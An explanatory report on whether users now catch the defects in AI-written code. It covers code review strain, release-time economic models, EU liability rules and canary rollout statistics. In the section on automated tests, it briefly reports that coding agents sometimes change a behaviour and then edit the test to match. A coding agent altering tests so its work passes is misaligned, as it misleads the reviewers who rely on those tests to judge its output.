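# End users as the de facto testers of AI-written software

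## How software is checked, and when users become the testers

Software testing checks whether a program does what it should. Most of it happens before release, when the people who build a program read the code, run it on chosen inputs and try it out in private. Some of it happens after release, when users run into faults that every earlier check missed, which engineers call escaped defects. Over the past two years, companies have used language models to write much of their code. These models produce code faster than people can read it, and the worry is that users now do more of the checking.

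AI-written code means code that a language model mainly produced, whether or not a person reviewed it. Whether AI wrote a faulty line is a separate question from whether anyone could have caught the fault before users encountered it. People also write catchable bugs, and a model can write a bug that no sensible check would have found.

### From a written change to live use

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers use discount codes at checkout. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. Before anyone reads the result, software tools check the code without running it, which engineers call static analysis. These tools can catch a misspelled name, a word where a number belongs and some well-known security mistakes. They have no information about the shop's discounts, so they would miss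 a formula that takes off 10 dollars instead of 10 percent.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the main codebase. The reviewer, traditionally a colleague, can catch problems that no tool has a rule for, such as the formula contradicting the shop's policy or the codes being short enough for anyone to guess. But reviewers miss a lot, and different reviewers miss different things. *Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay on checking the output of coding agents, describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on the same 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and in 93.4% of them, only one of the four had flagged anything. Some of those flags were surely false alarms, but one pass by one reviewer probably still misses many real problems.

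Automated tests usually run while the pull request waits. Each test feeds the program an input and compares the output with an expected answer. For example, a $50 basket with a 10% code should cost $45. Because all the tests run again on every change, they are very good at catching old behaviour that new code has broken. They can't catch a bug in a case that nobody wrote a test for. If no test tries several codes on one basket, all the tests pass even when the last code pushes the price below zero. When the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, the same misreading of the request can end up in both. *Agentic Code Review* advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code, because agents sometimes alter a behaviour and then alter the test to match.

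The team next tries the change in a trial environment, a private copy of the shop with invented customers and fake money. The parts run together here for the first time, and the team may find that the checkout page and the payment service handle currencies differently, or that someone forgot a setting. The copy lacks conditions found in the real shop, such as customer records from fifteen years ago, old phones, and thousands of people paying in the same minute. The team then merges the change into the main codebase, where it can conflict with something a colleague merged an hour earlier, so careful teams run the tests again on the combined code. Some teams merge first and use the trial environment afterwards. Release then puts the change into production, the live system that real users depend on. Many companies start with a small share of users and widen the release in steps, which engineers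 call a staged rollout.

Every stage of checking before release compares the code with somebody's idea of what it should do. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, gave the usual names to the two questions this raises. Verification asks whether the team is building the product right, and validation asks whether it is building the right product. Mathematical proof is the strongest form of verification because it can show that code meets a written specification for every possible input, but it can't show that the specification was a good idea. Suppose the discount feature works exactly as specified, but shoppers without a code see the empty box, leave to look for one and never come back. The team can find the negative price without shoppers, but it can learn about this problem only from them. A dozen shoppers, recruited for an afternoon before release, might be enough.

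Behaviour that nobody specified falls between these two cases. For example, a code may be set to expire at midnight without anyone having decided whether that means the customer's midnight or the shop's. *Agentic Code Review* lists such questions among the work that stays with people, because an AI reviewer examines the code that exists and rarely flags a requirement that nobody wrote down. An experienced tester might well have asked about midnight before release, but other gaps are found only in use, so a missing specification doesn't show whether a defect could have been caught earlier.

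### When users are the verifiers

Users find bugs in all software, so a user finding one is little evidence of how well the maker checked. Users were the de facto verifiers if three conditions hold: a check before release could have found the defect at reasonable cost, no check did, and a user was the first to discover it while using the software.

The negative price meets the test if a customer comes across it. A crash that happens only on one model of phone, when the connection drops during a particular half second, probably fails the first part, because finding it in advance would mean trying a huge number of combinations. A fault that the team knew about and released anyway fails the second part, because it affects users but they aren't the ones who discover it. If the shop runs a scripted purchase on the live system every minute, and the script hits the fault before any customer does,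 the defect has escaped but no user found it.

Most disputes will be about "reasonable cost". It is fairer to weigh the cost of a kind of check across all the changes it would apply to against the harm it would prevent, because after a failure the single test that would have caught it always looks inexpensive. *Agentic Code Review* similarly says that the proper depth of review depends on what happens when the code breaks, how long the code will be used and how many people have to understand it. A hobby project with a dozen users can skip checks that a payment system needs. AI also changes which checks are reasonable. If an agent can write fifty tests of odd cases in a few minutes, the maker has less excuse for missing some defects that were once too expensive to look for.

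Some users volunteer for beta tests, agreeing to try unfinished software, usually in exchange for early access. They expect faults and often describe them well, but they tend to be enthusiasts, who don't use software the way other people do. Complaints and bug reports come from users who never agreed to test anything and only wanted the product to work. These reports arrive after the harm is done, and many users never send one, but they reveal faults that no machine would detect, such as a bill that the person paying it can see is wrong.

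Production telemetry is the data a live system records about itself, such as errors, delays, crashes and usage. It covers nearly all users, most of whom never notice it. A jump in failed payments can alert an online shop within minutes, before anyone complains, but it reveals the problem only because real customers' payments have failed. Telemetry is weak at catching mistakes that don't disrupt the program. If the shop charges every customer two percent too much, the data shows purchases being completed as normal.

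### Users as testers before AI

For decades, software makers have tested programs in-house, then given a "beta" version to outsiders before the official release. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond made this practice a principle in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system. Its best-known chapter, *Release Early, Release Often*, praises Linus Torvalds, who began Linux, for treating users as co-developers. Course notes on the essay put the average gap between Linux releases at a few weeks and the shortest at a few hours.

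Raymond's argument depended on users like those of early Linux, many of whom could read the source code, find a fault and send back a repair. They also knew the software might have faults. A shopper whose discount code fails can do little except complain or leave.

The web then extended the practice to people who had never volunteered. A program that runs on its maker's servers needs no installation, so the company can change it for every user at once, many times a day. Google kept the "beta" label on Gmail from 2004 until 2009, by which time it had many millions of ordinary users. The same happened with software that people bought and installed, once makers could send fixes over the internet after the sale. Microsoft has issued security fixes for Windows on a fixed day each month since 2003.

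Users were testing software long before language models could write it. AI increases the amount of new code relative to the number of people who can check it.

### How much code AI writes, and who reads it

By mid-2026 professional developers attributed about half of their code to AI. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), which covers more than 500 companies that use DX's tools for measuring engineering work, put the share at 52.7% between April and June, up from 24% in the last quarter of 2025. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed over 15,000 developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), and they reported that agents generated about 47% of their code in full. That share varied widely, with around 22% of respondents using agents for more than four fifths of their code.

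These are people's own estimates. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) defines the measure as code that AI generated without major human rewrites, and treats the answers as a guide to how much work developers delegate, a looser measure than a count of lines. Records from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, also show AI's share rising. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that in September 2026 more than 40% of pull requests there began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is higher.

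Individual companies give larger numbers. Google said in April that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve this code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges.

Other methods give much smaller estimates. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and estimated that AI wrote 29% of them in the United States. It first appeared in January, before the steep rise in spring. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for labels in 5,682 repositories behind widely used open-source packages, and found that 5.32% of the changes saved in July 2026 disclosed any AI involvement. This is a minimum, since developers can use AI without labelling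 it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adds that the fraction can depend heavily on what one counts, such as scripts that are run once and thrown away. "About half" seems the best single figure for professional work in mid-2026, but it doesn't measure lines of code or how much of the code went unreviewed.

*Agentic Code Review* explains that review used to keep pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than engineers can read it. An agent can produce a thousand lines in the time it takes to read a paragraph, and a careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need more than three hours to review them.

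The changes have also become harder to read. The median pull request at DX's client companies grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. Rojas reports that 87% of the pull requests agents started on GitHub touch more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest. Brian Houck, a scientist at DX, said in the company's podcast episode *AI in engineering* (2026) that reviewers are more likely to rubber-stamp large changes, though Houck had not yet studied whether size affects failures. Reviewers also have less information, because teams usually throw away an agent's reasoning once the code exists, whereas a human author can explain why the code looks as it does. One developer quoted in *Agentic Code Review* felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

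*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard researchers Chen and Stratton (2026), provides the strongest evidence that reading code is now the constraint. It uses work records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all, assuming that the groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, a larger share of changes needed revision, and the firms' finished output did not grow in proportion to their code.

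More comments and revisions suggest that reviewers were still catching problems, so a slow queue is not necessarily bad for users. The risk to them depends on how a firm shortens it. The firm can have other models do some of the reviewing. *Agentic Code Review* reports that an automated reviewer raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%, but warns that models reviewing models tend to share blind spots, especially within one family. Alternatively, the firm can merge changes that nobody has read closely, which leaves users to find any faults the tests missed.

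## Why a seller may release software before testing is finished

Testing costs money and delays sales, and each extra day usually finds fewer defects than the day before. At some point a seller loses more by waiting than it saves by finding another defect. In 1980 the software reliability researchers Okumoto and Goel worked out when that point comes, and much of the later research on release dates builds on their model. The timing depends heavily on how much of the harm from a missed defect falls on the seller.

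### The release-time model

Suppose a program contains *a* defects when testing begins, and testers find the same fraction, *b*, of the remaining defects each day. With 100 defects and *b* = 0.1, they find about ten on the first day, and about five a day once 50 remain. After T days, the expected number found is

a(1 − e^(−bT))

and the expected number left is a·e^(−bT). *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) derives this curve from a one-line differential equation, in which the rate of discovery equals *b* times the number of defects left.

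Fixing a defect costs c1 before release and c2 after it, where c2 is larger. Each day before release costs c3. If users eventually find every defect that remains, the total cost is

c1 × a(1 − e^(−bT)) + c2 × a·e^(−bT) + c3 × T

*Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, by Nagaraju and Fiondella, uses c3 for the cost of a day's testing. Other researchers, starting with Koch and Kubat in 1983, added a penalty for releasing late, and in this report c3 includes both.

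One more day of testing finds *b* times the number of defects left, and each of those finds saves c2 − c1. Testing is worth continuing as long as the day's savings exceed c3. It stops being worthwhile when the number of defects left falls to

c3 / (b(c2 − c1))

Solving for the release date gives T = (1/b) × ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a program has 100 defects and testers find about 10% of the remaining defects each day (*b* = 0.1). Fixing a defect during testing costs 1 (c1), and each day of testing costs 4 (c3). A defect that escapes costs 2 to repair and does 3 worth of harm to users. A seller who bears both costs tests for about 23 days and releases the program with 10 defects left. By then, testers find about one defect a day, and finding it before release saves 4, which equals the cost of the day's testing. If users absorb the harm, an escaped defect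 costs the seller only 2 (c2), so finding it before release saves just 1. That seller tests for about 9 days and leaves 40 defects.

The earlier release saves the seller about 25 and costs the users an extra 90, so together they are about 65 worse off. This can happen even if the seller is careful and honest. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes an extreme case in which testing or delay costs so much that the cheapest policy is not to test at all. In this example, not testing is cheapest if an escaped defect costs the seller 1.4 or less.

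### Which of these things AI changes

The initial number of defects, *a*, affects the release date but doesn't appear in the formula for the number left. The table starts from the seller who bears the full cost of a defect and changes one thing at a time, except in the third row, which also fixes the release date.

| Change | Days of testing | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 10 |
| Twice as many defects at the start | 30 | 10 |
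| Twice as many defects, but release still on day 23 | 23 | 20 |
| A day of delay costs twice as much | 16 | 20 |
| An escaped defect costs the seller 3 instead of 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Testers find defects half as fast | 32 | 20 |

More code doesn't by itself explain why more defects would reach users. If AI doubled the amount of code and changed nothing else, the seller should test for another week and release no more defects than before.

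But more code probably does lower *b*. If the same testers have twice as much code to cover, each part gets half the attention, and *b* halves. The best policy is then to test for 46 days and leave 20 defects, so the number that escape grows in proportion to the code. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models this by making the cost of a given rate of discovery proportional to the size of the program. A seller who hires more testers raises c3 instead, and just as many defects escape. To prevent this growth, the cost of checking code has to fall about as fast as the cost of writing it.

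Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, which suggests that checking has not kept up with the amount of code being written. A firm that keeps its old release schedule anyway fits the third row of the table. Fixed schedules are common because a launch date may depend on a trade fair, a contract or a promise to investors, none of which changes when there is more code to check.

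Competition could push a seller to release sooner. If a rival with coding agents can copy a feature in a week, the advantage of being first is brief, and each day of waiting puts more of it at risk. I expect this to matter more for consumer apps than for payroll software, which customers rarely switch.

AI can raise or lower the rate of discovery, *b*. An agent can write tests far faster than a person can, which raises *b*. But its tests can repeat its own misunderstandings, and engineers who didn't write the code know less about where to look for bugs.

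AI makes repairs cheaper both before and after release, and how much this shortens testing depends on who bears the harm from defects. Suppose AI halves the cost of every repair but leaves the harm to users unchanged. A seller who bears the full cost, including that harm, then tests for about 22 days instead of 23 and leaves 11 defects instead of 10. A seller who pays only for repairs tests for about 2 days instead of 9 and leaves 80 defects instead of 40. The common argument that companies can release sooner because repairs are now cheap is therefore much stronger where defects do little harm.

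### Weak points of the model

The model treats all defects as equally easy to find and equally costly. It counts a misaligned button and a fault that deletes customer records as one defect each, and in real programs the defects that appear only under rare conditions stay hidden much longer than the curve implies. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* gives a far more pessimistic estimate of testing, in which finding even a third of a system's errors would probably take more than half of the system's useful life.

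The basic model also assumes that every repair works and adds no new defects. Hurley (2022) lists patches that broke this assumption, including one VMware released in October 2021 that attackers could get around. The model has a single release date, but a web company may change its program many times a day. The model fits such a company better if each batch of changes counts as a small release with its own defects.

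A seller also has to estimate *a* and *b* during testing. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried this on records from a project with 397 known faults, using made-up costs of $100 for a repair before release, $15,000 for one afterwards and $20 per unit of testing time. They updated their estimates at regular intervals, as a real team would. The formula first indicated release at 30,500 time units, but the cheapest release time turned out to be 79,397. Releasing at 30,500 would have cost 21% more than the minimum. Waiting until 51,000, after the formula had indicated release at many consecutive checks, would have brought the cost within 0.3% of the minimum.

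Nagaraju and Fiondella add that most formulas of this kind are "either unused or untested". The model is more useful for identifying the pressures that lead to early release than for choosing a release date.

### Repairs after the sale

A software maker can write a patch once and copy it to every customer at almost no cost, whereas a car maker that finds a fault after the sale has to repair each car. The cost of a patch per customer therefore falls as the market grows. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) studied how this affects release dates. The journal version concludes that it gives a seller reason to release earlier with more bugs and fix them later, when more customers will benefit. Compared with a monopolist selling physical goods at similar costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product but spends more on fixing it after release.

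In the same model, the monopolist releases *later*, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because customers gain from having the product sooner, and the seller can't collect all of that gain through the price. In the example above, suppose each day of delay also costs users 4 in lost use. The best release date for seller and users together is then about day 16, with 20 defects left, and a seller who ignores the users' loss releases a week too late.

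Users may be better off getting software with some defects than waiting longer for it. Whether a real seller releases too early or too late depends on which it neglects more, the harm that defects do to users or the benefit users would get from earlier access. Competition pushes towards earlier release. When Arora and colleagues added a second seller to their model, the seller whose product offered more value released earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and more investment in patches.

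When software runs on the seller's own servers, the seller bears more of the cost of defects, which in the basic model would lead to longer testing. *Patching the Cloud* models this kind of business and finds that the seller instead releases earlier, with more defects, fixes a smaller share of them and still earns a larger profit. Making sellers pay more for defects may therefore fail to lengthen testing if the way they sell and run the software also changes.

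A company can also keep testing after release. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* compares this with stopping at release, for large systems that a developer builds for one client. With continued testing, the best release date is earlier and the program has more undetected bugs at release, but users run into fewer failures because the testers find many of the bugs first.

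### Customers' error reports as a substitute for testing

Many programs report their own failures to their makers. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) describes how Microsoft automatically collected error reports from about a billion machines, sorted them into groups and used the groups to decide what to fix first. August and Niculescu quote a 2002 memo in which Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said such reports had helped the company address, in a single update, 29% of the errors involving Windows XP and the programs running on it. The reports are valuable partly because testers often can't reproduce an error caused by something in the customer's own machine, even with the same input.

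August and Niculescu treat users' defect reports as a form of testing. Before release, the company's testers find a fixed fraction of the remaining defects each day. After release, the testers stop, and the fraction found each day is the number of users times the share who send reports times the fraction each reporting user finds. If testers find 10% of the remaining defects a day and each reporting user finds 0.001%, it takes 10,000 reporting users to match the testers, and a popular program would quickly have more than that.

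August and Niculescu found that when more users report defects, a company should release earlier if defects badly damage its reputation and reports are cheap to process, because fast discovery then limits the damage. But reports can be expensive, since staff have to read them, reproduce the fault and remove duplicates. One study that August and Niculescu cite found that recognising a duplicate could take over 20 minutes. If processing costs are high relative to the damage to reputation, and users find defects slowly compared with the testers, more reporting makes it better to release later and find more of the defects in-house. Language models can probably sort reports much more cheaply than people can, which would favour earlier release.

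Beta testing lets a company get bug reports before the general release, with less damage to its reputation. In the same model, a larger beta group can lead a company to release either later or sooner. A company with a careful development process and low report-processing costs tends to extend the test, because the extra users make each additional week more productive. A company tends to release sooner when reports are expensive to process.

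Ordinary customers, unlike beta testers, haven't volunteered to test the software. They may be able to turn off error reporting, and August and Niculescu allow for users who do so because of privacy concerns or interruptions to their work, but these customers still have the defects. It would be fairer to let people choose a later, better-tested version, or to pay them for taking the early one.

*Market Segmentation and Software Security* models a related bargain over security updates. The seller charges customers for the right to decide whether to install updates and gives a discount to those who accept them automatically. The discount pays users for giving up control but doesn't compensate them when an update is faulty. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) describes another proposal, which would make sellers liable for users' costs of installing patches. In the release-time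 model, this raises c2, so sellers would test for longer.

### How law changes what a defect costs the seller

Many software licences offer the program "as is" and cap what the seller must pay if it fails, often at the price of the licence. Where courts enforce these terms, they keep c2 low, and the seller's main remaining costs are repairs and lost customers.

The European Union is about to override such terms for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies first put on the EU market or into service on or after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they weren't careless. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. A product is defective if it lacks the safety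 that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the same test applies whether a person or a model wrote the code. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. An app that wipes a family's photos could lead to a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a shop that overcharges everyone by two percent, though customers may have other rights under national law. The rise in c2 could therefore be large for the maker of a heating controller and close to zero for the maker of accounting software.

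A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The European Parliament and Council removed that defence for defects caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while the manufacturer still controls the software. Older products stay under the previous rules, but according to Product Law Perspective (2026), a substantial later modification or update can bring them under the new ones. A seller who plans to release first and repair later therefore takes on liability for the repairs as well.

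A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is much harder than showing that a check would have been unreasonably expensive. Injured people have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it doesn't. Companies may need good records of their tests, including tests of code that no employee has read closely.

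The law won't take effect in every EU country at the same time. Countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows that Croatia did so in June, while Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in November. Court decisions showing how much sellers have to pay will take longer.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A customer's complaint can trigger these deadlines, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains, and the duty to report continues after the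 manufacturer stops supporting the product. According to TechTarget, the duty doesn't cover routine bugs or flaws that the manufacturer patches before anyone exploits them. The act's wider security requirements for products take effect in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

Reporting makes it harder for a company to fix an exploited flaw quietly, but it doesn't compensate anyone. A manufacturer that fails to provide security updates could be liable under the Product Liability Directive for the resulting damage, according to a passage of the act reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*.

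Aviation and medicine rely less on what happens after release because regulators require evidence beforehand. Aviation authorities certify an airliner together with its software, and the usual standard, DO-178C, requires more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, engineers have to show, among other things, that their tests exercise every condition behind every decision in the code. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they are sold, and its review includes evidence of how the maker tested the software.

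Such rules set a minimum amount of checking that a seller must do even if a rival is about to launch. They also make people wait, including patients who might have benefited from an earlier release. To reduce the delay for updates, the FDA can approve a plan that describes specific future changes and how the maker will test them. The maker can then release those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

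## How staged rollouts work and what live traffic can reveal

Most software needs no regulator's approval, so its makers can finish testing it on users. They usually do this through a staged rollout, which limits how many people a defect can hurt. How much a rollout reveals depends on how many requests the first users make, how often the defect appears, and whether the company records what breaks.

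### From employees to everyone

Suppose the online shop has tested its discount feature and is ready to release it. The company's own staff often get it first and use it in their ordinary work, which engineers call dogfooding. Microsoft's *Deployment strategies* describes staff as the first of several "rings". Early adopters come next, then a broad group, then everyone, and a change moves to the next ring only when measurements from the current one meet set criteria. Staff forgive faults and report them well, but they are few in number, rarely pay with an expired card, and tend to have new laptops and fast connections.

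The canary is the first small group of users or servers to get the change while everyone else stays on the old version. The name comes from the birds that miners carried underground because gas overcame them before it overcame people. The shop might send 1% of requests to servers running the new code. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, which describes a rollout tool Spotify sells, says the canary usually lasts between a few hours and a day, after which the release goes to 10%, 50% and 100%.

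Cloud companies also stage releases by location. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a change first goes to two "canary regions", according to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*. These complete regions host Microsoft's own services, several outside services and a few customers who accepted an invitation. Engineers run stress tests there and deliberately cause failures to rehearse for disasters. A pilot phase then tries the change on more kinds of hardware before it spreads region by region. Microsoft pairs each region with another for backup storage and updates one before the other, so that a bad change doesn't damage both at once. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the system that monitors Azure's rollouts, found that more than a fifth of them lasted over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

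Developers have less control over releases of phone apps. Apple lets them spread an automatic update over seven days, starting with 1% of users. A developer who finds a fault on the second day can pause the release but can't remove the new version from phones that already have it.

### What to measure, and against what

A canary is a controlled experiment on users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its handbook on running reliable services, describes the new code as the treatment and the users still on the old version as the control. The comparison is essential because a small canary barely changes the overall figures. If 20% of requests fail in a canary that takes 5% of the traffic, the error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which could be mistaken for normal variation. Measuring the error rate separately for each version makes the fault obvious.

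The two groups also have to run at the same time. A team that replaces the old version on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's is partly measuring the difference between a working day and a weekend. Even a simultaneous comparison can be unfair, because a server that has just started behaves differently from one that has run for a week and has its most-used data in memory. Kayenta, a canary tool from Netflix and Google, deals with this by starting new servers on the old code. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that it compares the canary with these servers rather than with the main fleet.

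Kayenta then judges each metric separately using the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the measurements from both groups together and checks whether the canary's cluster towards one end more than chance would explain. It classifies each metric as a pass, too high, too low or lacking data, according to *How canary judgment works*, part of the documentation for Spinnaker, the release tool that Kayenta belongs to. It then combines the results into a score out of 100. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a "marginal" threshold of 75, then adjusting both with experience. It also recommends measuring delays, errors and how close the servers are to full capacity.

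Each added metric makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 12 independent metrics has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of harmless releases will trigger at least one. Google advises using perhaps a dozen metrics at most, ranked by how well each one reflects a problem that users would notice, because engineers who get too many false alarms switch the canary off or ignore it. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system at Google that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, and reports incidents in which engineers there disregarded a failed canary and released broken software. It also reports that good health metrics are "surprisingly rare".

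Averages can hide a fault as well. Netflix measures how long a film takes to start after someone presses play. A new version might leave the average unchanged but make a few viewers, probably those with slow connections, wait much longer. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) therefore compares the whole spread of waiting times in the two groups.

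The canary and the control usually share a database, so a canary that overloads the database slows both groups equally and the comparison shows no difference. This weakness is hard to remove, and Google advises also checking against fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

### Waiting, stopping and going back

Google's canary service needs at least five minutes of data, which is enough to catch a version that crashes on starting. Other faults appear only when certain people use the software. Microsoft sets a minimum "bake time" for each stage of an Azure rollout so that both office workers in the morning and gamers in the evening use the changed version. A central policy fixes these times, and developers can't shorten them. Microsoft makes rare exceptions, for example when a critical security fix has to go everywhere at once.

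Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic failures on Azure came within an hour of a rollout. Their system runs a quick analysis of the hour before and after each change and a slower one that covers 30 days. One fault in their records surfaced more than 32 hours after release. Faults that surface late often need a particular trigger, such as a customer opening a certain folder.

Engineers tend to check test results repeatedly while data is still coming in. Lindon and colleagues saw this at Netflix, where developers reran Kayenta's tests during a canary even though the tests are valid only if run once. If someone runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times as the data builds up, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Netflix addressed this with a set of sequential tests, which keep the false-alarm rate at its stated level however often anyone checks, so the team can stop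 a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Software can stop a rollout automatically. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* says a rollout should halt immediately on any alert about a problem that affects users. It also says teams should track product usage, since an absence of complaints may mean that nobody can access the product.

CloudKitchens, which processes restaurant orders, at first reversed a release whenever any check failed. Dauginis and Chen say in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that this caused many needless reversals and annoyed the engineers. The company now sorts its checks by how much it trusts them. The most reliable ones reverse a release at once, less proven ones call an engineer, and experimental ones only write to a log. Reversals need to be fast because a fault affects more customers each minute. With 1,000 orders a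 minute and 5% of them in the canary, a fault that takes three minutes to reverse can affect 150 customers.

Rolling back a release means returning users to the earlier version. Some companies keep the old version running alongside the new one so they can roll back just by rerouting traffic. This requires twice as many machines.

Feature flags let a team turn off one feature without undoing the whole release. For example, a shop can put the code for a new discount inside an "if" statement that checks a setting. The setting starts off for everybody, so the code is installed before any customer can use it. The team then turns it on for 1% of customers and gradually for more, and can switch it off in seconds. Flags also create more versions to test, since 20 independent on/off flags allow just over a million combinations. Changing a flag also changes the live system, and Microsoft puts configuration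 changes through the same stages as code because a new setting can activate a dormant fault.

A rollback restores the old program but doesn't undo the new version's changes to the data. If the discount feature saved orders in a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. Careful teams first release a version that reads both formats, and only later release one that writes the new format.

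Rolling back an update can even make matters worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and reused an old flag to switch it on. On the eighth server, the flag activated a defunct program that began sending unwanted orders to the stock market. Engineers then removed the new code from the other seven, which started the defunct program on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

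### How rare a fault a canary can find

Take a service that handles 10 million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to the canary. Suppose the new version breaks one request in 100,000 at random. If *n* is the number of requests and *p* is the share that the fault breaks, the chance that it shows up at least once is about

1 − e^(−np)

Here *np* is 1, so the chance is 63%. Raising it to 95% requires an *np* of about 3, or 300,000 requests, which takes three days with a 1% canary or one day with a 3% canary. Conversely, a run of *n* requests without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

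So far this assumes that nothing else goes wrong. On a real service, perhaps 0.1% of requests fail anyway because phones lose their signal or banks refuse cards. The canary then has about 100 errors a day, give or take about 10 by chance, so nobody would notice one more.

The table shows the rarest fault that a 1% canary would catch four times out of five on such a service. The figures are for a team that accepts a false alarm on about one harmless release in 20 and knows the old version's error rate exactly.

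| Length of canary | Requests | Errors expected anyway | Rarest fault it would probably catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 350 | 0.35 | 1 request in 130 |
| 29 minutes | 2,000 | 2 | 1 in 400 |
| 24 hours | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 7 days | 700,000 | 700 | 1 in 10,000 |

Running a canary longer has diminishing returns. Seven times the traffic reveals faults that are less than three times as rare. Catching the one-in-100,000 fault by counting errors would take about 62 million requests, or 20 months of a 1% canary. After a full release, the same fault would break 100 requests a day.

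Spotify says a small canary can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra delay of 200 milliseconds, but it leaves subtler comparisons to later stages with more users.

A fault that produces its own kind of error is much easier to find. If the discount feature fails with a message that has never appeared before, the 100 ordinary errors don't hide it, and the chance of seeing it within a day is again 63%. This is a good reason to sort errors into groups before counting them, as Microsoft did with its crash reports.

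Waiting also does little to reveal faults that depend on who the user is. Suppose the discount feature fails for 100 customers whose accounts are fifteen years old, and the shop picks 1% of customers at random for the canary and keeps the same ones throughout. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is in the canary. If so, the fault can't appear until the shop moves to a wider ring, however long it waits.

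Every fault that a canary catches has already passed the pre-release checks and reached someone. Dauginis and Chen report that canaries at CloudKitchens blocked more than 1,100 bad releases between July and September 2025, about 12 a day. Many of these releases could have caused trouble for far more customers, but each had already handled live traffic. The people in a canary usually have not agreed to take part, though Azure's invited customers have.

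### Fifty changes a day

Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements. With a 24-hour wait, that allows one release a day. A team whose coding agents produce 50 changes a day would have to batch changes, shorten the wait or overlap canaries.

The team could put all 50 changes into one canary, but a single bad change would hold up the other 49. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of code changes at Amazon Prime Video cause incidents. At that rate, 92% of batches of 50 would contain at least one bad change. To find a single bad change, the team could split the batch in half, test each half and repeat, which would take about six rounds. If the fault appears only in live traffic and each round lasts a day, the search would take about six days,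 during which the agents would write another 300 changes.

Alternatively, each change could have its own 29-minute canary. As the table shows, the rarest fault the team would probably catch would then be one that breaks one request in 400, instead of one in 4,000. A fault that breaks one request in 1,000 would usually go undetected, and would break 10,000 requests a day after full release. Short canaries also run at a single time of day, so a change released at ten in the morning would not be tested by evening gamers during its canary.

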